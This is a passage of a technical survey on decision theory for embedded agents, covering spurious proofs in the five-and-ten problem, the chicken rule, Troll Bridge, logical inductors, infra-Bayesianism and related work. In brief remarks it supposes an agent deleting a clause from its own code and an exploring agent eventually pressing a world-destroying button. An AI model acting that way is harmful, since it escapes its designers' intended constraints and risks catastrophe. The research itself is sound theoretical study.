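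"Just take the ten" gives the right answer here, but it doesn't help anyone write a better program. A decision rule has to derive from a description of the world that the $10 is worth more, and that description already determines what the agent will do. "Take whatever provably pays more" is a rule, but this agent takes the $5 by following it.

### Valid proofs from a bad source

One might blame the agent's search for the trouble and have it check proofs from someone else. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev shows that this isn't enough. Action 1 pays 5 and every other action pays 10. The agent receives a proof, checks it, and takes action 1 if the proof is valid and establishes that action 1 is best. A malicious program supplies the proof. It searches for a proof of this statement:

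If the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it takes any other action, it gets at most 5.

If the statement has a proof, the malicious program finds it and the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The agent therefore gets 5 instead of 10, even though it checked every step correctly.

The same thing can happen without malice. Suppose the world program runs a long calculation before it pays the 10. An ordinary proof that the other action is better has to include this calculation, but the spurious proof can omit it and so may be much shorter. A designer might sensibly make the agent begin with the actions likely to have the shortest proofs, and this could lead it to the bad action. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the agent could make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

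### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov's remedy was an extra clause: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Slepnev used it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reveals whether a given program will ever stop. The agent can use it to find out whether a given statement has a proof, so it no longer needs a length limit. Its rule becomes:

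1. If PA proves that you won't take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action *a*, find a *u* such that PA proves "A = a → U = u". If some action has no such *u*, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest *u*.

The first step is the *chicken rule*, named after the game in which two drivers head towards each other to see who swerves. Under this rule, a proof in PA that the agent won't take the $10 would make it take the $10, so PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA is sound, the agent therefore never uses the rule.

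Including the chicken rule is enough to remove the spurious counterfactual. PA can prove from the world program that taking the $10 pays 10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 pays 0, it could prove that the agent won't take the $10, which the chicken rule makes impossible. So only the correct payoff is provable, and the agent takes the $10. The same argument shows that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

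We can see that the agent will never use the clause, but PA can't prove this. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. PA therefore can't prove that it will never prove something false about the agent and trigger the clause, so it can't rule out any action.

The oracle is convenient but not essential. In *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), Slepnev's agent first finds a payoff for every action, using proofs of length at most *L*. It then looks for proofs shorter than 10ᴸ that it won't take some action, and takes any action for which it finds one. Suppose one of the payoffs was spurious. If the proof of that action's true payoff isn't exponentially longer than the spurious proof, the two together give a proof, within the new limit, that the agent won't take the action. The agent then takes it, making the proof's conclusion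 false, which can't happen if the axioms are sound. This version can still fail when the proof of the true payoff is exponentially longer.

*Threatening to do the impossible* (2023), which rediscovered the rule, gives a tongue-in-cheek version for people, in which someone walking past a lake who concludes that they definitely won't jump in has to jump in. This is absurd as advice to a person and hard to feel comfortable with in a machine. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge and might delete the clause if it could edit its code. The clause is also hard to extend to probabilities. The obvious alternative there is to choose at random occasionally, which leads to problems such as Troll Bridge.

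### Starting from the top

Benson-Tilsen proved a theorem that makes the chicken rule harder to dismiss. His agent also has a halting oracle. For each action, it checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the action leads to. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. The theorem assumes that the agent's payoff depends only on its action, and that the world is *transparent*, meaning that PA can prove the true payoff of each action.

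Even so, the order in which the agent tries payoffs matters. Suppose it tries 0, 5 and 10 in that order for each bill, and breaks ties in favour of the $5. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, then "A = 10 → U = 0" would be provable, and the agent would record 0 for that bill. It would record at least 0 for the $5 bill, so it would take the $5. PA can therefore prove that if "the agent won't take the $10" is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves the statement itself. The agent takes the $5, and would do so even if the other bill were worth $10 million.

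If the agent tries 10 first for both bills, a proof that it won't take the $10 would make it record 10 for that bill and then take the bill, so no such proof exists. More generally, Benson-Tilsen shows that when the agent knows in advance only which actions and payoffs are possible, the only searches guaranteed to find the best action are those that start, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any possible one.

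One way to do this is to put an imaginary infinite payoff at the head of each list. Whenever PA proves that the agent won't take an action, it also proves that the action would yield an infinite payoff, so the agent prefers to take it. This is another form of the chicken rule, and Benson-Tilsen says his result shows that playing chicken is the only way to win. The result only compares search orders for one kind of agent. He calls it "some small evidence" that agents who can see every consequence of their beliefs may have to limit their self-knowledge.

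Soares and Fallenstein's version of proof-based UDT also starts with the best outcome. It looks for a policy that provably leads to that outcome and moves to the next best outcome if there is none. When the agent is judging its own options, this procedure works without a separate chicken clause.

### Judging a program that always outputs "Low"

The protection disappears when the agent judges another program's options. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", when the payoff is 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low", and ask what it should have done. PA can prove that the program doesn't output "Med", so it can also prove that if the program outputs "Med", the payoff is 3. The program has no chicken clause to prevent such proofs, so the search for the best policy may return "Med", although "High" is better.

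Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a program must be before it counts as having options. Even if a program like this one has none, any more than a rock with "Low" written on it does, a usable theory of logical counterfactuals should cover more than the agent's own choices. To settle how one computation depends on another, we may need to know what would follow if a calculator, or an opponent with a very simple strategy, gave a different output. Slepnev acknowledged this limit in 2010, writing that an agent using his method to reason about another agent would "fail miserably".

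### An action that pays unless you provably avoid it

Benja Fallenstein, who first noticed the danger of spurious proofs, found a case in which the chicken rule itself misleads the agent. Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it yields 0. If PA is sound, an agent that takes action 1 gets 10, because PA can't have proved that it doesn't, so action 1 is clearly better.

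An agent that uses PA and the chicken rule takes action 2. Let Q be the statement "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that PA proves Q. It also proves that action 2 pays 5.
2. The agent would then take action 1 in only two circumstances: if PA proved that it doesn't, or if PA proved that action 1 pays 10.
3. A proof that action 1 pays 10, together with the proof of Q, would also give a proof that the agent doesn't take action 1.
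4. So if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it doesn't, and the payoff is 0. Q is therefore true.
5. PA can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves Q. The agent compares 0 with 5 and takes action 2.

The chicken rule kept action 1 possible by having the agent take it in only one situation, when PA has proved that the agent won't. In PA, assuming that the agent takes action 1 therefore implies that this situation holds, and action 1 happens to yield nothing in it.

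The example doesn't contradict Benson-Tilsen's theorem, because this world isn't transparent, since PA can't prove that action 1 yields 10. An agent with stronger axioms avoids this mistake, but one can construct a similar problem in which it errs. Troublingly, the agent has no sign that anything is wrong. For each action, it can prove exactly one payoff, just as it would in a problem it understood perfectly.

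### Do shorter proofs mark the true counterfactuals?

The spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem are indirect. You can show that taking the $10 bill yields 10 just by reading the world program, but to show that it yields 0, you have to prove that the agent won't take it. A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested calling a conditional silly if the quickest way to prove it is to disprove its "if" part. Slepnev replied that the formal system could be rigged to make the non-spurious proofs longer.

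Scott Garrabrant later proposed a bolder version at a workshop. Suppose "if X, then Y" has a much shorter proof than "if X, then not Y". He conjectured that Y is then what would really have happened if X had been true. He deliberately left "much shorter" and "really" undefined. Most participants thought the conjecture had to be false, but for a while nobody could find a counterexample.

Sam Eisenstat found one, which he sets out in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Mathematicians have every reason to think that PA is consistent, so action 1 would pay 10. But PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0:

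1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. Then PA must be consistent.
2. Since the agent took action 1, PA proves "A = 1 → U = 10". PA can verify that it proves this, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.
3. PA is thus consistent and proves the supposition in line 1. Adding that supposition to PA therefore can't lead to a contradiction.
4. So PA with the supposition added proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that.
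5. PA therefore refutes the supposition, which means that it proves "A = 1 → U = 0".

PA can't prove that action 1 would pay something other than 0, because it can't prove its own consistency. If PA were inconsistent, the agent would take action 1 and get 0. The conjecture therefore implies that taking action 1 would pay 0 and make arithmetic inconsistent.

One commenter considered the idea that an agent would make arithmetic inconsistent by freely choosing action 1, but mostly didn't believe it. That doubt seems right, for the same reason that Drescher's agent doesn't control a digit of pi.

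The conjecture still fails if the agent searches only proofs of length at most *n*. PA then proves both that action 1 yields 0 and that it yields 10. The length of the proof that it yields 0 grows only logarithmically with *n*, while any proof that it yields 10 must be longer than *n*, since otherwise the agent would find it and take action 1.

Eisenstat locates the mistake in line 2, where the argument goes from the agent's action back to the proof search that caused it. CDT rules out such backward reasoning, and Pearl's version does this by cutting arrows in the causal graph. Eisenstat concludes that nobody yet has a good equivalent for logical deduction, which has no arrows to cut.

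*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the conjecture by adding the facts we care about to the assumptions. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and that PA is consistent. These assumptions contradict each other, so anything can be proved from them, but some conclusions need longer proofs than others. A payoff of 10 follows almost immediately from the world program, while a payoff of 0 requires a proof of Gödel's theorem. The revised method scores each conclusion by comparing the length of its shortest proof with that of its negation, and here it favours 10.

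The idea has some intuitive appeal. A mathematician can say a fair amount about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because refuting that assumption takes a very long proof, but hardly anything about what would follow if 0 equaled 1. Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too, but *Counterfactual Induction* later used the comparison of proof lengths in a method that learns about mathematics over time.

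### Agents as formulas

Other researchers studied which problems the proof-based rule can be shown to work on. They replaced programs with formulas of *provability logic*, which keeps the symbol □ and its laws, including Löb's theorem, but leaves out the details of the code.

Fallenstein's *From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015) explains the translation. Suppose that action 1 pays 10 and action 2 pays 5, and that the agent takes action 1 exactly when it can prove that action 1 leads to 10. Let *p* stand for "the agent takes action 1". The world pays 10 exactly when *p* is true, so the agent's rule becomes

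p ↔ □(p → p)

where the double arrow means that the two sides are both true or both false. Since "p → p" is provable whatever *p* is, the right side is true. So *p* is true, and the agent takes action 1.

The definition of *p* refers to *p*, but this is harmless because a formula for the agent's action that mentions the action only inside □ has exactly one solution, up to equivalence. So one can, in principle, calculate what any such agent will do in any such world. The restriction makes sense for an agent that can only reason about its world. The world can run the agent, so its formula may also mention the action outside □.

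Fallenstein then proved an optimality result for this provability-logic version of UDT. For every problem in which the outcome provably depends only on the action taken, there is a true statement that, when added to PA as an axiom, lets the agent get the best outcome any agent could get.

The statement added in the proof is the correct list of which action leads to which outcome, but much less specific axioms are enough. One can add that PA is consistent, then that PA with this axiom is consistent, and so on, until the agent can work out the list itself. Suppose action 1 leads to the better outcome if PA is consistent, and action 2 does if it isn't. With PA alone, the agent can't prove what either action leads to, so it takes an arbitrary default action. If it also has the axiom that PA is consistent, it takes action 1.

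*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a stronger result. The agent does at least as well as any other decision theory that can be written in provability logic, as long as the agent's axioms can prove what that theory would choose in the problem and what it would get.

This theorem is probably the best result for proof-based UDT, but its scope is narrow. How strong the axioms need to be depends on the problem, and for any fixed set of axioms, someone can design a problem that rewards only agents that act differently from the one using those axioms. The theorem also probably doesn't cover Fallenstein's example with the 10 and the 5, where the payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent.

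### Editing the source code

A later patch avoids "if" statements with false conditions. To evaluate an option, you edit the agent's source code so that it returns that option in the present situation and otherwise behaves as before. You then prove what payoff the edited agent would get. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent edited to take the $10 gets $10, and one edited to take the $5 gets $5. Because these proofs are about different programs, the original agent can know which bill it will take without creating the problem that arises from Löb's theorem.

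A reader objected that the patch is basically CDT, since replacing the agent's output is the same as Pearl's do(*a*). The patch's inventor answered that it was only meant to make the easiest decisions solvable, and conceded that it does badly in some games between programs that can read each other's code. Suppose your opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only if your cooperation depends on theirs. To evaluate cooperating, you consider a version of yourself edited to cooperate no matter what. The opponent would defect against that version because its cooperation doesn't depend on theirs, so you conclude that cooperating gains you nothing, and you defect too.

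A reader had made a similar suggestion when discussing Slepnev's model without proof limits, proposing to rewrite the world program as a function that takes the agent as an input. Slepnev pointed out that one can do this in many ways. If the world contains your code and a slightly altered but equivalent copy, a rewrite may replace one and miss the other, and you would then defect against a program that always acts as you do. Benson-Tilsen keeps the more awkward "if I do this" statements for much the same reason. Replacing the agent would give correct answers in the simple worlds of his theorem, but he wanted to understand agents that can recognise their copies by deduction.

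## Defining "what would happen" by probability and learning

Agents that rely on proofs run into problems because they may be able to prove which action they will take. Another informal fix is to keep the agent uncertain about its own choice. If every action has a nonzero probability, the answer to "what would happen if I took the $10?" is the expected payoff conditional on taking the $10. Turning this into a decision rule requires probabilities for statements about computations and a reason to trust the conditional probabilities for actions the agent hardly ever takes.

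Demski and Garrabrant warn that adding a little uncertainty is not enough. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still follow the spurious proof within that 95%. If it doubts only its hardware, it will treat any unusual choice as a sign of a fault, as the agent does in the cosmic-ray case.

### Prices for mathematical statements

Under ordinary probability theory, you can't be uncertain about the result of a calculation. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. This fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, and a statement can't be less probable than something that implies it. You would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as you are that 1 + 1 = 2.

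Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe a way to have such doubts and reduce them by thinking. A *logical inductor* is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It treats each probability as a price. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Every day a theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements, and simple programs called traders buy and sell shares at that day's prices. The procedure has to satisfy one condition:

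Logical induction criterion: no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss

If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. If shares in "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" kept selling for 20 cents, a trader could profit by selling them, so their price must approach 10 cents, provided that no fast method predicts the digits. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve requirements for good reasoning about mathematics. They designed logical inductors to meet only two of these, that a computer can carry out the procedure and that fast traders can't exploit it, and the other ten follow from those two.

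A logical inductor can have sensible beliefs about itself. Consider the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If traders bought whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold otherwise, no price would be stable. The definition therefore requires traders to adjust their orders continuously as the price changes, which guarantees a stable price exists.

These results hold only in the long run, and the procedure is far too slow to use. The results also don't guarantee sensible answers about impossible suppositions. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. The probability that it is false tends to zero, but probabilities conditional on its being false aren't guaranteed to be reasonable. For a deterministic agent, the supposition that it takes any action other than its actual one is impossible in this way.

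### A bad estimate that nothing corrects

The obvious decision rule is EDT with a logical inductor's probabilities:

Logical-inductor decision theory: on day *n*, take the action *a* with the highest Eₙ(U | A = a)

Here Eₙ is the expectation according to day *n*'s prices. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows how an agent following this rule could take a $5 bill instead of a $10 bill every day:

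1. One trader starts with most of the money. It bets heavily that if the agent takes the $10, it will get nothing. The bet is conditional, so everyone gets their stake back if the agent doesn't take the $10.
2. The other traders are too poor to move the price, so the agent expects about $0 from the $10 bill and $5 from the $5 bill.
3. The agent takes the $5.
4. The bet about the $10 is void, and the trader loses nothing.
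5. The next day, the trader makes the same bet.

This doesn't violate the criterion, because nobody can make money from a bet that is always void. The estimate is as wrong as the spurious counterfactual in the proof-based version, and both survive because the agent never takes the action that would refute them.

*Passing Troll Bridge* (Diffractor, 2018) points out a gap in this argument. The theorem prover eventually proves that taking the $10 pays $10. A trader who buys shares in that statement can then no longer lose, so the standard construction stops limiting its bets, and the trader can outbid the rich pessimist. Diffractor still suspects that the order in which proofs appear could lead a logical inductor to take either bill. A reply to Garrabrant's post adds that the five-and-ten problem is only an illustration. The difficulty matters most when the agent can't prove what its actions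 pay and has to learn from experience, and in that case no such trader opposes the pessimist's bet.

### Acting at random now and then

The usual remedy is *random exploration*, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise follows its estimates. Eventually it takes the $10 and receives $10. The pessimist's bet then counts, and the pessimist loses it. After enough of these losses, the estimate rises, and the agent takes the $10 in all but a small fraction of rounds.

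The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it might treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. Exploration can also be dangerous. Demski notes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that if one option is a button that destroys the world, an agent that keeps exploring will eventually press it.

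A deeper problem is that acting at random may have different consequences from acting on purpose. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, you are applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read your source code. Stealing at random may benefit you, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't think a single anomaly is worth punishing. But if you were someone who steals on purpose, you wouldn't get the job. An agent that learns from its random thefts will therefore draw the wrong conclusion about deliberate ones.

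Garrabrant's version resembles Newcomb's problem, and we can illustrate it with numbers. You take a $5 or a $10 bill, plus a bonus of $100 times the probability that a predictor gives to your taking the $5. The predictor knows exactly what you know, so it can't tell when you will explore. Suppose you take the $5 in 99% of rounds. The bonus is then $99 in every round, so you get $104 when you take the $5 and $109 when you explore and take the $10. You learn that the $10 bill is better. Once you take it in 99% of rounds, the bonus falls to $1 and you usually get $11. The $10 bill still looks $5 better, so you keep favoring it.

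The same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent who tries to copy your moves. The opponent doesn't predict your random defections, so they earn you a high payoff and you learn to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too. Random exploration breaks the link between your choice and the opponent's prediction, much as CDT does when it cuts the arrows leading into an act.

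### A secret worth keeping

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns facts that the agent has already worked out. Suppose that a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that you know its value but a powerful predictor doesn't. You again take a $5 or a $10 bill. If the bit is 1, you also get $100 if the predictor foresees that you would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1, which yields an average of

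0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $110 = $57.50

A learning agent takes the $10 every time and gets $10. When the bit is 0, taking the $5 instead just costs it $5. When the bit is 1, nothing it does affects what it would have done if the bit had been 0.

This is a form of counterfactual mugging, and the same structure appears wherever people keep secrets. In a game from Demski and Garrabrant, Alice draws a high or a low card, each equally likely, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she hides every card, Bob says ½ and she loses 25 cents each time. When she draws a low card, showing it would cost her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on every high card, or 50 cents per game on average.

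UDT hides the card because it judges policies from the prior. A logical inductor, however, has no fixed prior to return to, because its beliefs improve through calculation as well as observation. The agent could use the inductor's beliefs from an earlier day, but that leaves open how long it should think first.

### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem in which an agent decides badly even with good probabilities. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, who devised the problem as a counterexample to the use of proof lengths. You want to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will destroy it if you cross for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. You can instead wade through the stream.

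| | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cross for a good reason | 10 |
| Cross for a bad reason | −10 |
| Wade | 0 |

The version for a proof-based agent works like that counterexample: the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Wading is understandable there, because the agent can't prove that crossing is safe, but it is strange that the agent proves the bridge would have collapsed.

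An agent that works with probabilities ought to do better, since it can weigh a small risk against a large gain. Suppose it gives probability 1 to everything that PA proves and follows this rule:

- If crossing has probability zero, cross. If wading has probability zero, wade.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation, and wade if they are equal.

The first clause is the chicken rule in terms of probability, and it prevents division by zero. The troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses because of that clause, which the troll considers a bad reason. Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

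1. Suppose that PA proves Q. The agent then gives Q probability 1.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. It can't have crossed because crossing had the higher expectation. By Q, that expectation is −10, and wading is worth 0.
4. So it crossed because crossing had probability zero.
5. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. Lines 2 to 5 show that if PA proves Q, then Q is true. PA can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves Q.
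7. The agent gives crossing an expected value of −10, and wades.

The argument doesn't depend on how large the risk is. If the agent assigned probability *q* to its logic being inconsistent, and so to crossing for a bad reason, the expected value of crossing should be 10(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 10 − 20*q*, which is positive for any *q* below one half. Yet the agent wades even if it considers an inconsistency almost impossible, and it would still wade if the loss from a destroyed bridge were only a millionth of a unit.

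Changing the tie-breaker to favour crossing doesn't help, because the troll can also count a tie as a bad reason. Random exploration doesn't help either, because crossing by chance isn't a good reason. Demski points out that exploration is related to the chicken rule. An agent can take any action it gives probability zero, take any action it gives a probability below ε, or take every action with probability ε. Each version keeps untaken actions possible but gives the troll something to punish. Demski claims that an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops.

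### Is it a mistake not to cross?

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the agent should expect the bridge to collapse.

Demski replied with an example from chess. You see that sacrificing your queen would let you checkmate your opponent in four moves. But you reason that only poor players sacrifice their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so you don't sacrifice. Demski conceded that this can be sensible if you already have grounds to doubt your skill, but argued that it is absurd if your only reason for calling the move foolish is that you expect to follow it with foolish moves. The probabilistic agent at the bridge has no reason to think crossing is foolish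 except the circular argument.

Another commenter distinguished the agent from someone watching it. If you know the agent's code and see it start to cross, you should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect the bridge to collapse. The agent shouldn't use the same inference to choose, because its logic determines its action and not the reverse. This seems the best diagnosis. It makes Troll Bridge similar to the smoking lesion, with inconsistent logic in place of the inborn condition, and explains why a rule that conditions on its own acts gets both wrong. But it doesn't provide a replacement rule, which would still need a way to separate an action's effects from what the action merely implies.

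Diffractor tried to make the agent cross the bridge by changing the logical inductor. The argument against crossing depends on a proof of Q making the agent believe Q, which happens in a standard inductor because traders can bet without limit on a proven statement. Diffractor caps how many shares each trader can move in a day, so that a rich trader who favours crossing can keep its price up even after a proof appears. The agent then keeps crossing, except when it explores, if the theorem prover isn't biased against reports of safe crossings and if a conjecture about gamblers with unequal bankrolls holds. Diffractor calls the construction "horribly hacky". Demski objects more generally to loosening the agent's respect for logic, since such an agent passes up free money on proven statements and the only reason to allow this is that it helps at the bridge.

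In 2021, Demski proposed keeping the agent's counterfactual expectations separate from its conditional ones. Suppose the agent's counterfactual expectation for crossing is 10, and it chooses by that expectation. If PA proved Q, the conditional expectation would fall to −10, but the counterfactual one could stay at 10. The agent would still cross for a good reason, so line 3 fails, and so does the proof of Q. Without that proof, the conditional expectation can also stay at 10. The two expectations are then equal in practice and differ only within the hypothetical argument. Demski wants them to agree because he thinks a bookmaker could otherwise exploit the difference.

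Demski hasn't constructed a rule that produces such expectations in general. "Expect 10 from crossing" is an informal fix until someone explains where the 10 comes from, but it identifies the step a rule would have to block.

### Testing what others promise

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid defining what would have happened. They state instead how an agent should learn over an endless series of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

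- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent keeps testing its recommendations, and the total by which the rewards fall short of the promises grows without limit.

This removes the pessimistic estimate. Suppose the $5 bill is worth 0.5 and the $10 bill is worth 1, and the agent always takes the $5 and estimates 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises 1 outbids that estimate in every round, so the agent must test it, and each test yields the promised 1. To satisfy the conditions, the agent must raise its estimate to 1, which it can justify only by taking the $10 in nearly every round.

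The approach also covers a problem on which ordinary expected utility theory contradicts itself. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the sure 0.5 in this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical truths would know its choice, and would then prefer the option it does not choose. A learning agent only receives 0.5 or 0, so it learns to take the sure option.

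Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents learn to earn at least as much as any option guarantees. If an option's payoffs are random, or look random to the agents, they learn to earn at least its average payoff. A program with limited computing power can meet the conditions. If two of these agents play a game repeatedly, they can settle on any pattern of play in which each does at least as well as it could guarantee on its own. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one such pattern, but the theorem doesn't imply that they will reach it. The theory assumes that the agent cares only about the current round's reward, and it doesn't determine what to choose in a decision that comes only once.

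### Preparing for the worst case

Bayesian learners usually need the truth to be among their hypotheses, a condition called *realizability* or a *grain of truth*. An agent that is smaller than its world can't expect to meet it. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Diffractor introduced in 2020, lets a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members of the set. It judges each policy by the worst of them:

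Infra-Bayesian rule: choose the policy π that maximises the lowest expected utility of π over the distributions in the set

If the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least this lowest value. The cautious buyer who refused both of the seller's boxes used a similar rule, and in both cases the decision depends on what someone puts in the set.

Infra-Bayesian updating keeps a record of what the agent would have received in the cases it has ruled out. Suppose the agent would have received 8 if a fair coin had landed heads, but it lands tails. Ordinary updating drops the 8. The infra-Bayesian update keeps a weight of 0.5 on tails and adds a constant of 0.5 × 8 = 4, so an option worth 6 on tails scores 0.5 × 6 + 4 = 7, the same as before the toss. It then rescales the scores in the same way for every option. Keeping this record stops the agent from abandoning a plan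 merely because its worst case has changed.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agents of this kind. When the agent's set contained only one distribution, its choices exactly matched those of an ordinary Bayesian agent in four test problems.

For Newcomb's problem, they put $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chooses a probability *p* of taking one box, and a predictor with accuracy α reads *p* before filling the box. The expected payoff is

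11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

The expected payoff rises with *p* if α is above 0.55, so the agent should then always take one box. At α = 0.9, for example, one-boxing pays $9 on average and two-boxing pays $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 rounds, the agent always took one box when α was above 0.55 and took both boxes when α was below 0.55.

The result depends on strong conditions. The programmers gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the fact that the predictor responds to its policy, so it had nothing to learn. Each policy also had a single expected value, so the worst-case rule had no effect. The agent one-boxed because it evaluated policies instead of acts, but EDT also one-boxes when the predictor's accuracy is above the same threshold, 0.55. Aryal and colleagues argue that their agent one-boxes for the right reason, while EDT misses the causal structure, but this experiment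 can't distinguish the two.

Two other experiments do test the worst-case rule. In one, the agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine. An unknown mechanism resets each arm's chance of a reward every round, between 30% and 70% for arm 1 and between 40% and 80% for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, however often arm 1 does better, because arm 2 guarantees at least a 40% chance. A Bayesian agent may choose arm 1 if its prior favours that arm, although Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that one with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2.

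In the other experiment, one arm pays 1 with a probability of 70% and the other with a probability of 30%. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian starts with one. *Regret* is how much less an agent earns than the best policy would. The median totals were:

| Chance of a risky world | Bayesian's prior for it | Infra-Bayesian regret | Bayesian regret |
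|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 |

With the badly wrong prior, the Bayesian suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. But when the world was almost certainly safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian because of its caution. These agents handle only small problems with finitely many outcomes, in which one round doesn't change the next. The experiments show that the rule can run on a computer, but they don't test whether an agent using it could learn that it is facing a predictor.

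### Predicting yourself along with the world

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) have the agent predict its own actions as well as its observations. Its hypotheses describe whole universes that contain the agent, so its own behaviour can be evidence about how others will behave. If it believes that another player reasons as it does, deciding to cooperate gives it reason to expect the other player to cooperate too. The agent chooses by EDT and cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an exact copy of itself.

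A *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone, treats each player's choice as independent of the others'. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives:

- In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is best by its own beliefs about the universe, including how its actions correlate with those of others.
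- In an *embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is best given the similarities that really exist between the agents.

Suppose two players each believe there is a 90% chance that the other will match their move. EDT then recommends cooperating, as it did with an imperfect copy, so both cooperate. This outcome is a subjective embedded equilibrium, but it is an embedded equilibrium only if the players really are similar enough for cooperation to be best.

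The main theorem of Meulemans and colleagues is that if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses, the agents' play comes arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. To show that agents can meet this condition while considering every computable universe, they use a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may consult it. The agents' prior favours universes with short descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so these agents expect others to resemble them before seeing any evidence of it.

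The theorem covers a wide range of games, but it applies only to idealised agents that no computer could run, and it guarantees only a subjective equilibrium. The two players who always cooperate never find out what would have happened if one of them had defected, so their 90% could be quite wrong. Similarly, if an agent always takes the $5 and believes it would get nothing by taking the $10, it correctly predicts everything that actually happens. Its policy is best by its own beliefs, which is all a subjective embedded equilibrium requires.

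## Deciding how long to think before committing

An agent whose beliefs improve with thinking, as a logical inductor's do, has to choose when to stop thinking and act. When others respond to how the agent decides, knowing more can leave it worse off, even though extra knowledge seems to have no downside except the time it takes. The informal fix is to choose a policy early, before knowing too much, but a formal rule based on this fix has to specify how early.

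### A predictor the agent can outthink

Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor completely. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but she knows its decision rule and how much computing power it has, and she bases her prediction on that.

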